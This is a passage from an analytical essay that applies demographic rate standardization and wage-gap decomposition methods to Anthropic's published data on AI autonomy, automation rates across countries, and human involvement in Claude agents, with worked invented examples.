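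Direct standardization also gives the within-task effect, which equals the gap between the two products' standardized rates when the standard mix is the average of their own mixes. For A and B, that average is half quick edits and half refactors, which gives the 55% and 65% calculated earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993) accordingly treats standardization and decomposition as a single "dual problem". It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, but if a country's racial composition hardly changes between two years, it can't explain much of a change in the poverty rate. Similarly, the type of output could predict autonomy very well and still explain none of the gap between two products with the same mix of outputs.

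Economists have a regression version of this method, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. It splits the wage gap between two groups, such as men and women, into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in pay for the same characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, report that neither economist knew of Kitagawa's paper, and work out how the methods are related. If the outcome is a yes or no and every characteristic is a category, an ordinary linear regression gives exactly the same answer as Kitagawa's method. The regression version can also handle characteristics that vary continuously, such as the length of a script.

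Kitagawa wrote about rates, but the algebra works equally well for average scores on a scale from 1 to 5. It needs only the shares and the averages, so, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, researchers can split a gap without access to individual records. This is useful when the records are private conversations.

### Why the choice of weights matters

For A and B, the weights make no difference, because B's lead is the same on both kinds of task. They do matter for products C and D from the previous section, where C is better at quick edits (90% against 80%) and D at refactors (50% against 30%). Suppose that quick edits make up 80% of C's sessions and 20% of D's. C's crude rate is then 78% and D's is 56%, a gap of 22 points. There are several correct ways to divide it:

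| Rates used for the composition effect | Mix used for the within-task effect | Composition effect | Within-task effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's | D's | +36 | −14 | none |
| D's | C's | +18 | +4 | none |
| Average | Average | +27 | −5 | none |
| D's | D's | +18 | −14 | +18 |
| C's | C's | +36 | +4 | −18 |

Every row adds up to 22. But D is 14 points better within tasks with D's mix as the weights, and C is 4 points better with C's mix, because each product is better at the kind of task it mostly gets.

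The last two rows use one product as the reference for both effects, which leaves something over. This is the interaction term:

interaction = sum over all strata of (difference in share) × (difference in stratum rate)

With D as the reference, the interaction is 0.6 × 10 + (−0.6) × (−20) = 18 points. If D took over C's mix but kept its own rates, its overall rate would rise by 18 points. If it took over C's rates but kept its own mix, its overall rate would fall by 14. Doing both would raise it by 22 points, 18 more than the sum of the separate changes, because C's higher rate on quick edits would apply to many more sessions and its lower rate on refactors to far fewer. Kitagawa's averaged weights assign half of the interaction to the mix effect and half to the rate effect. This convention treats the two products alike, but it doesn't follow from the data.

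In Anthropic's comparison, two thirds of the 0.37-point gap is about 0.25 points, and the remaining third is about 0.12. Different weights would probably shift these numbers. The gap for scripts is more than 0.5 points, and coding makes up much more of the work in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. If other kinds of code resemble scripts, weighting the output types by Claude Code's mix would give a larger within-task effect than weighting them by the mix in chat and Cowork.

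The direction of the within-task effect is much more certain than its share of the overall gap. Claude Code leads in 26 of 31 task types, so the effect would be negative only if the other five types had a lot of weight or large gaps in the opposite direction. The overall comparison is therefore right about which product gives Claude more autonomy, at least by this measure, but it overstates the difference by about half.

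The comparison group also mixes chat with Cowork. Cowork is itself an agent, so its sessions may well score closer to Claude Code's than ordinary chats do. If they do, chat alone would trail Claude Code by more than 0.37 points, and the combined group's gap would shrink as Cowork's share of the group grew, even if people used each product the same way as before.

### Blog posts, scripts and the choice of model

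The clearest evidence of a difference in working style comes from conversations that produced blog posts and articles. Anthropic found that the requests and the tasks behind them were similar in Claude Code and in chat and Cowork. But the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

People step in far more often in chat, but the transcript may not capture all of their work. Claude Code can write a draft straight into a file on the user's computer, which the user can then edit by hand. In a chat, the same person might ask Claude for each correction. Thirteen rounds in chat compared with one in Claude Code therefore doesn't mean that people put thirteen times as much work into the posts they wrote in chat.

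People might also delegate more in Claude Code because they more often use a better model there. Opus, Anthropic's most capable line of models at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic checked this explanation by comparing conversations that used the same model. Among those with Sonnet, another line of Claude models, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the product probably matters more than the model.

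The 0.25 gap is what remains after adjusting for the type of output, while the 0.26 gap is among Sonnet users, whatever they were producing, so the second figure doesn't confirm the first even though they are nearly equal. Holding both output type and model fixed would give a different gap. If the model accounted for 0.11 points of the overall gap (0.37 minus 0.26) and the mix of outputs for a separate 0.12, only about 0.14 points would remain. That is probably too low, since people who build apps are likely to choose Opus more often than people who want an explanation, and the two adjustments would then partly overlap. The calculation also assumes that the Sonnet gap is typical of other models. Still, some of the 0.25 points that the decomposition attributes to delegation could come from better models.

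### What else the within-task effect contains

The within-task effect is what remains after adjusting for task mix, so economists often call it the "unexplained" part. *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026), which applies the method to ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, notes that this part also includes the contribution of unobserved factors.

Research on wages shows that giving the unexplained part a single name can be misleading. Oaxaca interpreted the unexplained part of the wage gap as the effect of discrimination. But the economists David Card and Alan Krueger later found that a year of schooling had raised Black men's wages less than white men's partly because Southern states had given Black students worse schools. "One year of education" covered schooling of different quality, and the decomposition counted the resulting wage gap as a difference in pay for the same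 education.

"Scripts and code snippets" is also a broad category, which could include a three-line command or a program of several hundred lines. Appel and colleagues made the same point about debugging, which can mean correcting a small error or refactoring a whole codebase. If the scripts people write in Claude Code are larger, some of the 0.53-point gap reflects a difference in tasks. Size seems to matter, since across output types in chat and Cowork, average autonomy rises with the amount of text the model typically has to process and generate (a correlation of 0.68). That correlation compares output types, so it doesn't prove that longer scripts get higher scores than shorter ones, though they probably do.

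People also choose which product to open. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* (2026) reports that software development is a small share of a sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, because developers tend to use Claude Code for it. Sorting sessions by output corrects for much of this, but a developer who writes a blog post in Claude Code may still be more willing to delegate, whatever the product, than a marketer who writes one in chat.

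Anthropic's survey of users, which linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their sessions, gives some reason to suspect such differences. Compared with men in similar occupations, women had a 6.3 percentage point lower share of sessions in Claude Code and a 7.3 point lower share of automated sessions. This could mean that people's delegation habits influence which product they choose, or simply that Claude Code sessions are more automated and women have fewer of them.

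The survey data could help separate the two explanations, because Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person across all three products. Comparing the same person's blog posts in chat and in Claude Code would remove any lasting differences between people. Even then, someone might choose chat on a particular day because the post is delicate and they want to work through it line by line, in which case chat would not have caused the 13 rounds.

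This matters more than the exact split for someone deciding whether to move their writing from chat to Claude Code. The 0.25-point gap measures how differently people now work in the two products on outputs with the same label. It would predict what happens after a move only if the product itself causes the difference.

### Averaging a scale from "none" to "extreme"

A classifier's errors matter less if they are random, because they mostly cancel out over many conversations. Appel and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude app conversations, and used internal and synthetic data to check it on API traffic. They describe the results as "directionally accurate" and warn against treating them as exact.

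An error that affects one product more than another would not cancel out. A Claude Code transcript often has one short prompt followed by a long series of actions, and the classifier might give that format a high score even when the prompt left little to decide. The error would then raise Claude Code's score for every type of output, and the decomposition would count all of it as within-task effect. There is no evidence that this happened. Researchers could test for it by scoring Claude Code and chat transcripts by hand for the same type of output and checking whether the classifier's errors differ.

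The scores from 1 to 5 also only rank levels of autonomy, but averaging them assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A gap of 0.37 points could mean that 37 of every 100 conversations score one level higher, or that about 9 of every 100 move from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), which would be a very different change in how people work.

Unequal steps between autonomy levels can even reverse a ranking. Suppose every chat scores 3, while half of all coding sessions score 2 and half score 5. Coding has the higher average score, 3.5 to 3. But if the five levels stood for 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 decisions left to Claude, chat would have the higher average, 10 decisions to 7.

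The remedy is to compare the shares of conversations that reach each level. If Claude Code had the larger share at 2 or above, at 3 or above, and so on up to 5, its average score would be higher under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. The size of the gap and the split into two thirds and one third would still depend on the numbering. A single cutoff, such as the share of conversations that score 4 or above, removes that dependence. Kitagawa's formulas can split a gap in that percentage without any assumption about the distance between "none" and "extreme", although someone still has to choose the cutoff.

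## Automation rates across countries after adjusting for tasks

Kitagawa's formulas split a gap between two groups, but a comparison of more than a hundred countries needs a different method. Appel and colleagues used a version of indirect standardization in an earlier Economic Index report, published in September 2025. They found that people in countries that use Claude heavily delegate less to it than people elsewhere would on the same tasks.

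### What counts as automation

The data are a random sample of one million conversations from the Claude.ai chat app during one week in August 2025. A Claude model sorted the conversations by how the person and Claude worked together. In the two patterns that count as "automation", the user hands over a task. Claude then either completes it with little back-and-forth (directive) or the user reports back on how the result worked (feedback loop). In the three patterns that count as "augmentation", the user asks for explanations, works on something with Claude over several rounds, or asks Claude to check the user's own work. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, 49.1% of conversations were automation, 47% were augmentation, and the rest were neither.

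These are chats rather than agent runs, so a request for a cover letter counts as automated even if Claude answers in seconds and nobody had a chance to step in. The automation rate also includes feedback loops, which involve a person by definition, so it measures how readily people delegate rather than strictly measuring autonomy.

Appel and colleagues measured how heavily each country uses Claude by dividing its share of all conversations by its share of the working-age population. This index was 7 for Israel, 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India.

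Countries also use Claude for different tasks. Coding made up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. If people everywhere delegate coding more readily than, say, health questions, India would have a high automation rate even if Indians delegated each kind of task no more than anyone else.

### From task shares to an expected rate

The strata are tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that lists what people do in each occupation. For each country, the first step is to calculate

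expected automation rate = sum over all tasks of (task's share of the country's use × global automation rate for that task)

This equals the expected total from indirect standardization divided by the number of conversations. Direct standardization would be impractical here because most countries have too few conversations to estimate thousands of separate rates.

An epidemiologist would now divide the actual rate by the expected one and stop. Appel and colleagues fitted two regression lines across the countries instead, one predicting actual automation from expected automation and the other predicting the usage index from expected automation. A country's residual is its distance above or below the line. Finally, they fitted a third line to see whether countries with more use than their tasks predict also have more automation than their tasks predict. (The slope of this last line is the same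 as the one for the usage index in a single regression of automation on both the index and the expected rate.)

Take four invented countries, and suppose that the global automation rate is 60% for coding and 40% for everything else.

| Country | Usage index | Coding share | Expected rate | Actual rate | Observed-to-expected ratio | Usage residual | Automation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
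| K | 0.5 | 80% | 56% | 62% | 1.11 | −1 | +3 points |
| L | 2.5 | 80% | 56% | 56% | 1.00 | +1 | −3 points |
| M | 1.5 | 20% | 44% | 46% | 1.05 | −1 | +3 points |
| N | 3.5 | 20% | 44% | 40% | 0.91 | +1 | −3 points |

There are only two expected rates, so each of the first two lines runs through the average of each pair. K and L average 59% automation, so K is 3 points above the line and L is 3 below. M and N average 43%. In the last step, the automation residual falls by 6 points when the usage residual rises by 2, so the slope is −3 points per unit of the usage index. A line through the unadjusted figures would have a slope of −5.6. Almost half of that came from task mix, because M and N use Claude more on average and do less coding.

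### What the regression changes

L automates exactly as much as its tasks predict, yet its residual is −3. This is because the two pairs differ by 12 points in expected rate but 16 points in average actual rate, and the regression attributes all 16 points to tasks. If people in coding-heavy countries also delegate more for some other reason, this removes part of the difference that the analysis is meant to measure.

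Estimating the slope also reduces the problem with comparing observed-to-expected ratios. Products E and F, in the section on epidemiology, had different ratios only because their task mixes differed. If we plotted actual rates against expected rates for many such products, with the same rates on each kind of task but different mixes, the points would fall on a straight line and every residual would be zero. This is exactly true with two kinds of task but only roughly true with thousands, so the regression doesn't remove the problem entirely.

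The last step also moves from a ratio, which describes one country, to a slope, which describes a pattern across all countries. If the regression weights every country equally, as Appel and colleagues weighted occupations, a country with 500 conversations affects the slope as much as the United States, which has 208,000.

### Higher use, less automation

In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the version of the study with the clearest chart, the slope is −3.112 (p < 0.001). If two countries have the same expected rate, but one has India's usage index and the other has that of the United States, the line predicts about 10 points less automation in the country with the U.S. index. Usage accounts for 39% of the variation in automation that remains after the adjustment (R² = 0.394), and other factors, including chance, account for the rest.

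Anthropic's summary describes the slope as a roughly 3% reduction in automation for each 1% increase in use, which can't be right. At that rate, a country that used Claude 25% more than another would have about half as much automation, and some gaps in use are far larger than that. American use per person is 13 times India's. The chart measures use in units of the index and automation in percentage points.

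Users in heavy-use countries delegate less even after adjusting for tasks, a result Appel and colleagues called somewhat counter-intuitive. The adjustment accounts for the more varied mix of tasks in these countries, which includes more education, science and office work. They suggested that cultural and economic factors might matter, or that each country's early adopters, who make up most of the users where use is low, tend to automate more.

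Later evidence makes the second explanation less likely, at least if early adopters automate because they are experienced. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task with Claude over several rounds and much less likely to hand it over whole. If heavy-use countries have more of these long-standing users, experience might even explain why automation is less common there. Anthropic cautions, though, that people who stay for six months may have differed from the others from the start.

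Another possible reason is that people choose Claude over its competitors for particular purposes. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) points out that a country with little Claude use may simply prefer ChatGPT. Its few Claude users could then be an unusual group, such as developers who want code they can paste in and run.

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) found the country pattern again in data from November 2025. Heavy-use countries had less automation and also gave Claude less autonomy on the 1-to-5 scale from the previous section. Across American states, however, neither relationship was statistically significant. There are only 50 states, and they differ less from each other than countries do, so this is weak evidence against the pattern. It is still a reason not to assume that the country slope describes differences between people.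 Another is that, in the same report, more educated prompts were associated with less successful conversations across countries but more successful ones across states.

The slope could also differ between groups of countries. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* reanalyzed the link between income and use, rather than automation, and found a slope of 0.44 among middle-income countries, compared with about 0.7 for all countries together. Fitting the automation line separately within each income group would show whether its slope also varies.

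### Global rates that depend on the heaviest users

The global automation rates are calculated from all conversations pooled together, and 21.6% of those come from the United States. If that share were the same for every task, and Americans automated 10 points less than everyone else, the US rate would be only 7.8 points below the global rate, because the global rate includes US conversations and is lowered by them. For a country with 0.5% of conversations, a 10-point difference would barely shrink.

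The adjustment can also bias the slope. Suppose most tutoring requests come from rich countries, whose users prefer to work through problems with Claude. Tutoring then gets a low global automation rate, and the adjustment treats those users' habit as a feature of tutoring. The estimated relationship between use and automation would then be weaker than the real one. Calculating each country's expected rate from other countries' conversations would fix the first problem but not this one, because rich countries resemble each other.

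### Small countries and missing tasks

The analysis includes countries with at least 200 conversations. With 200 conversations and a true automation rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily put a country 5 points above or below its true rate. For the United States, the standard error is about 0.1 points. Sampling error in the automation rates lowers R² but doesn't bias the slope.

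Abuse is a bigger threat to these comparisons than chance. A single operation running thousands of similar requests can outweigh everyone else in a small country. In Utah, a notable fraction of the traffic looked like coordinated abuse, and the directive share was far above average. Appel and colleagues checked that this wasn't driving their results. Anthropic excluded the Seychelles from its November data because so much of the traffic there was abusive.

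Privacy rules then remove much of the task data from the countries that already have the least. Anthropic's system drops any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, so in a country with 200 conversations, a task needs at least 7.5% of all use to appear. Even the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, modifying software to correct errors, had a global share of only 6%. At that share, it would make up 12 of the 200 conversations and be dropped.

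The published data put conversations about tasks too rare to list separately in a "not classified" category, according to the documentation on Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index*. If an analyst gives that category a single global automation rate, two small countries with quite different tasks get almost the same expected rate. If the analyst drops the category, the expected rate depends only on the few tasks common enough to be listed. Either way, the adjustment corrects least for task mix in the smallest countries, which count as much as the large ones when countries are weighted equally.

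### How mislabelled tasks leave the adjustment incomplete

Claude assigns the task labels from a list of American occupational tasks. The list has no natural place for relationship advice or meal planning, both of which are more common in the United States than elsewhere. Work that is organized differently abroad has to go under the nearest American equivalent. Appel and colleagues also built categories from the requests themselves, which would avoid this problem, but these categories have a much higher privacy threshold of 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

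Wrong task labels can make adjusting for task mix much less effective. Suppose people in two countries behave identically, automating 60% of coding and 40% of everything else, but coding is 80% of use in one country and 20% in the other. Their automation rates are 56% and 44%, and the 12-point gap comes entirely from task mix. If the classifier mislabels a random fifth of coding conversations as "everything else" and a random fifth of the others as coding, a gap of about 9 points remains after adjusting for the labeled task mix.

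The labelled coding shares are now 68% and 32%, so the difference in mix shrinks from 60 points to 36. The reference rates also move closer together. If coding is half of all use worldwide, conversations labelled as coding have an automation rate of 56%, and the others have 44%. The expected rates are then 52.2% and 47.8%, a gap of 4.3 points. Indirect standardization would remove those 4.3 points and leave 7.7 that look like a difference in how people delegate, although no such difference exists.

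The regression can correct some of this. If the classifier makes the same errors everywhere, actual rates rise by almost 3 points for each point of expected automation, and the fitted line takes that into account. The regression can't correct errors that vary by country, as they would if the classifier were worse at some languages than others.

Labels can also be right but too broad, like "debugging" in the previous section. The same label can cover a student's homework in one country and paid work in another. *Economic primitives* found that coursework was most common in the poorest countries. If students hand over assignments more readily than professionals hand over their work, part of the pattern across countries comes from differences in tasks that O\*NET doesn't record.

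By the limit in the first section, even if automation rates differed by as much as 50 points between tasks, task differences that the adjustment missed would have to affect at least a fifth of use to produce the 10-point gap between countries with the usage indexes of India and the United States. The visible task differences offer little support for this explanation, since the usage index accounts for less than 1% of the variation across countries in the share of computer and mathematical tasks. Hidden task differences could well explain some of the slope, but they would have to correlate with use much more strongly than the broad categories do.

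The measured automation rate also depends on the classifier. When Appel and colleagues classified the same August conversations with an older Claude model, the rate was 45% instead of 49%. A 4-point error wouldn't change the slope if it were the same in every country. But it is larger than the difference the line predicts between countries one unit apart on the usage index, so even a modest tendency to misclassify conversations from some countries could affect the slope.

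### Automation on the API and on Claude.ai

Automation rates differ much more between products than between most countries. Appel and colleagues classified a million records from Anthropic's API in the same way and found that 77% were automation and 12% augmentation, compared with a nearly even split on Claude.ai.

API customers bring different work. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of their use, compared with 36% on Claude.ai, while education made up 4%, compared with 12%. But across the eight largest occupational groups, the API's gains in share add up to only about 12% of use. By the limit from the first section, this difference can explain at most 12 points of the roughly 28-point gap. The mix of tasks within each group could differ more, so task mix may explain more of the gap than these broad groups show.

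The comparison by task is stronger evidence. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API, but in only 47% on Claude.ai. If API customers delegated each task just as Claude.ai users do, a different mix of tasks would change how often each task appears but not which pattern is more common within it.

API customers might avoid tasks that need collaboration, which would raise the 97% without any change in how people handle a given task. But task mix alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. The API sample covered about 2,050 tasks, nearly all of them mostly automated. Claude.ai had somewhat over 3,000 tasks in November, of which 47%, or about 1,400, were mostly automated. Unless the API covers hundreds of tasks that never come up on Claude.ai, which seems unlikely given Claude.ai's wider range, hundreds of tasks must be mostly automated on the API and mostly collaborative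 in the app.

The 97% is probably too high, however, because the chart counts a pattern as zero when it has fewer than 15 records, the privacy threshold for publishing. Suppose a task has 60 records, with 24 directive and 12 in each of the three augmentation patterns. Augmentation is more common, at 36 records to 24, but the chart would show none because each of its patterns is below the threshold. This affects rare tasks on both products, but not the overall 77%.

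The 77% is also hard to interpret because each API record is a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If someone uses an app built on the API to revise a report over ten rounds, the classifier may treat each round as a separate request that Claude completed at once. On Claude.ai, the same ten rounds would be one conversation and would count as augmentation. Part of the difference within tasks therefore comes from how exchanges are recorded, and adjusting for task mix can't remove that part. Researchers could estimate its size by splitting Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and classifying those.

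## Human involvement in Anthropic's agents as the tasks changed

Task mix also distorts comparisons of a company's own agents over time, because the work people give them keeps changing. Anthropic has measured how human involvement varies with task difficulty and, in separate studies, how much the tasks changed between late 2025 and early 2026.

### Complex tasks on the API

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions agents take, from its public API. Claude read each one in context and judged how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. People were involved in 73% of tool calls overall, including 87% of those on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

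Anthropic's two explanations have different implications for adjusting for complexity. If people supervise complex tasks less because approving hundreds of steps is impractical, involvement should fall whenever the work gets harder. But if complex tasks mostly come from experienced users, who trust agents more, complexity is partly a stand-in for experience, and involvement would fall less when the same users took on harder work. Anthropic can't see how long API users have been using agents, so its evidence for the second explanation comes from Claude Code.

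All these percentages are upper bounds. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but transcripts labeled as having human involvement sometimes had none. For example, a transcript can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it.

This error doesn't necessarily exaggerate the 20-point gap. If Claude wrongly marked a fifth of the unattended calls at both levels of complexity as involving a person, the true rates would be about 84% and 59%, and the gap would be 25 points. The measured gap is too wide only if the errors are sufficiently concentrated in simple tasks, which is possible because moderating a message is simple. But for the errors to explain the whole gap, Claude would have to misjudge about 60% of the unattended calls on the simplest tasks and none on the most complex.

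If the rates for intermediate complexity levels lie between 67% and 87%, the overall rate must also lie in that range, whatever the mix. A shift toward harder tasks could therefore lower the overall rate from 73% by at most 6 points, and a shift toward easier tasks could raise it by at most 14. If a later study found human involvement in only 60% of tool calls, at least 7 points of the fall would have to come from something other than the mix of complexity levels.

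The mix here is measured in tool calls, so agents that take many steps count for more, as Anthropic points out. Suppose an agent does equal numbers of simple and complex jobs, making 5 calls on each simple job and 20 on each complex one. At the rates above, people are involved in 71% of its calls. If a new version makes 200 calls on each complex job, the figure drops to about 67.5%, although the jobs and the rates at each level are the same.

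### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

People seem to be more involved in Claude Code sessions when tasks are more complex. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic counted how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification and how often people interrupted it. Both increased with task complexity, but Claude's questions increased faster. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

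The two results can both be true of the same work. In this invented example, a turn is the stretch of work between a person's prompt and the point where Claude stops:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Actions | 400 | 4,000 |
| Questions and interruptions | 5 | 12 |
| Per 100 turns | 5 | 12 |
| Per 1,000 actions | 12.5 | 3 |

Complex tasks have more than twice as many stops per turn but a quarter as many per action, because each turn contains ten times as many actions. The API study measures whether a person was involved in each action, so it is closer to the last row than to the one above it.

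Correcting for task mix can therefore make an agent look more or less autonomous, depending on the measure. Suppose that complex tasks grow from 40% to 60% of the work, and nothing else changes. In the invented example, stops rise from 7.8 to 9.2 per 100 turns, so the agent looks less autonomous. With the API rates of 87% and 67%, human involvement falls from 79% to 75% of actions, so the agent looks more autonomous. Correcting for the harder mix would reverse both changes.

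Two of the Claude Code measures also diverge as users gain experience. Experienced users more often let Claude run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. It adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would make part of the increase a composition effect. Comparing new and experienced users on equally complex tasks would show how much of it is.

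*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic had found the opposite, with more questions from the agent than interruptions by users.

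The developers may be unusual, since they are early adopters who work in public. The definitions may also differ. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounts for only 13% of Claude's stops in Anthropic's list. Other reasons include offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering test results (21%) and asking for credentials (12%). A narrower definition of a question would produce a far lower count. A wider definition of human involvement would have a much larger effect, because users in SWE-chat corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts.

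### Steady medians and shifting extremes

Anthropic also tracked the length of Claude Code's turns. The median was around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined to about 42 minutes in February.

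The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that the influx of new users and the return to work after the holidays may have caused the decline.

Either change could easily move such an extreme percentile. Suppose that 5% of turns belong to ambitious projects, that 1 in 50 of those turns lasts more than 45 minutes, and that no turn outside these projects lasts that long. Then 1 turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If the number of turns doubles and none of the new ones belongs to an ambitious project, the share of ambitious turns halves to 2.5%. The 99.9th percentile then falls to the length that 1 in 25 ambitious turns exceeds, although nobody has changed how they work and the median has hardly moved. Similarly, a growing share of ambitious projects could have produced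 some of the rise before January.

Anthropic could test its two suggestions by following only the people who were already using Claude Code before January. If their longest turns also got shorter, the return to work is a better explanation. Otherwise, the newcomers are the likely cause.

Even for the same tasks, turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes sooner. Which of two groups of users has longer turns can also depend on the percentile compared. In SWE-chat, which covers a later period, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half as long as in Anthropic's data, but the 99.9th percentile was longer, at 55 minutes.

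Anthropic reports that its staff's success rate on their most challenging Claude Code tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate, which measures outcomes, covers only the hardest of four complexity levels, so it doesn't depend on how many hard tasks staff attempted. The average number of interventions covers all sessions, so it varies with how many of them involved hard tasks.

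If the complexity level with the most interventions averaged 8 more per session than the level with the fewest, at least 26% of sessions would have to change level to explain the whole fall in interventions. That would be a big change in four months, so staff probably did intervene less on similar tasks. Anthropic has already sorted the sessions by complexity, so it could show whether they did by publishing the average for each level.

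### How much the work changed in seven months

The mix of work in Claude Code changed a great deal between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people in that period. Claude sorted each session by its main purpose into one of nine kinds of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analyzing data rose from about 10% to 20%.

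The labels seem fairly reliable, at least for code. In more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code, the automatic records showed that lines of code had changed.

The gains for operating, writing and analysis add up to about 17 points, so at least 17% of the work shifted from one kind to another. If nothing else shifted, the limit in the first section means this change in mix could move the overall autonomy rate by up to 1.7 points for every 10 points between the highest and lowest rates for different kinds of work. With a 30-point range, it could move the overall rate by about 5 points in half a year, even if people treated each kind of work as before.

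The tasks also changed within each kind of work. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27% overall, and by about 43%, 34% and 32% for building, operating and fixing software. The overall increase is smaller than any of these three, so either the other kinds of work gained much less value or people shifted towards cheaper kinds. The average session labelled "fixing" was a bigger job in April than in October, and adjusting only for the kind of work would miss that change.

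Adjusting for some changes in mix is a mistake. In SWE-chat, "vibe coding", in which the agent writes at least 99% of the code that the user keeps, grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The agent's share of the code indicates how much people delegate, so treating this growth as a change in task mix and adjusting for it would remove part of the trend that an analyst wants to measure.

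A change in the mix of sessions would make little difference to the interruption rate. The rate differs by only 1.7 percentage points between sessions grouped by how much of the code the agent wrote, so moving 30% of turns from one group to another would change the overall rate by at most about half a point. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions stayed at a similar level over time.

### Experts and the number of actions per prompt

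The study of 400,000 sessions measures autonomy partly by how many actions Claude takes after each prompt, about 10 on average. Claude also rated the expertise each user showed at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A typical prompt led to about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones.

Experts may bring different work than novices, so Anthropic used a regression to compare similar sessions. It controlled for the kind of work, the estimated value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model family. With these held constant, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions per prompt. An expert is four steps above a novice, so the regression predicts about 41% more actions per prompt for an expert (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the unadjusted figures.

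A large part of the raw gap therefore seems to come from session differences that the controls capture. This comparison is rough because the regression fits one average step to the whole scale. If the step up from novice is unusually large and few users are novices, 41% is too low. The direction of the gap is more certain, because Anthropic found the gap between novices and experts within every kind of work and every band of task value, so splitting the sessions by either one produces no Simpson's reversal.

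The remaining 9% isn't necessarily an effect of expertise. Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by what people asked it to verify. A request to run the tests before finishing makes a user look more expert and also adds actions. Experts may also bring tasks that are larger in ways the controls don't capture.

Actions per prompt is one measure of who is in charge, and the share of decisions made by people or by Claude is another. In the same sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If the task mix shifts from planning changes towards carrying them out, Claude's share of all decisions could rise simply because more of them are about how to do the work.

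### When coding moves from one product to another

A product's task mix can also change when people move a task to another product. The March 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that coding was moving from the Claude.ai chat app to the API. Since August 2025, computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% as a share of Claude.ai use and risen by 14% as a share of API use. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the API sample included Claude Code.

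Such a move can lower the automation rate in both places without any change in how people handle a task. Suppose that Claude.ai has 400 coding conversations, 60% of them automated, and 600 others, 42% of them automated. The API has 1,000 records with an automation rate of 77%. Then half of the coding moves to the API and stays 60% automated:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 492 of 1,000 (49.2%) | 372 of 800 (46.5%) |
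| API | 770 of 1,000 (77.0%) | 890 of 1,200 (74.2%) |
| Both together | 1,262 of 2,000 (63.1%) | 1,262 of 2,000 (63.1%) |

When coding moves from Claude.ai to the API, the average automation rate falls on both, because the coding is more automated than Claude.ai's average and less automated than the API's. The same happens with any work whose automation rate lies between the two averages. If the coding moved back, both averages would rise.

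Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation became slightly more common on Claude.ai, while automation fell sharply in the API data. Shifts in tasks probably explain only some of this. Coursework on Claude.ai also fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

The way API work is counted may magnify the effect. Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. If each of the 200 conversations in the example became 10 API records, with 60% of the records still automated, the API's rate would fall from 77% to about 66%. The combined rate would also fall, from 63.1% to 61.6%, because the work in those conversations would be counted ten times.

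People may also handle coding differently once it moves to the API. Anthropic describes the shift as a move from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated workflows on the API. If 85% of the coding that moved became automated, and each conversation still counted once, the API's rate would rise to 78.3% and the combined rate to 65.6%, while Claude.ai's rate would still fall to 46.5%. People would be delegating more overall, but anyone who looked only at Claude.ai would conclude that they were delegating less.

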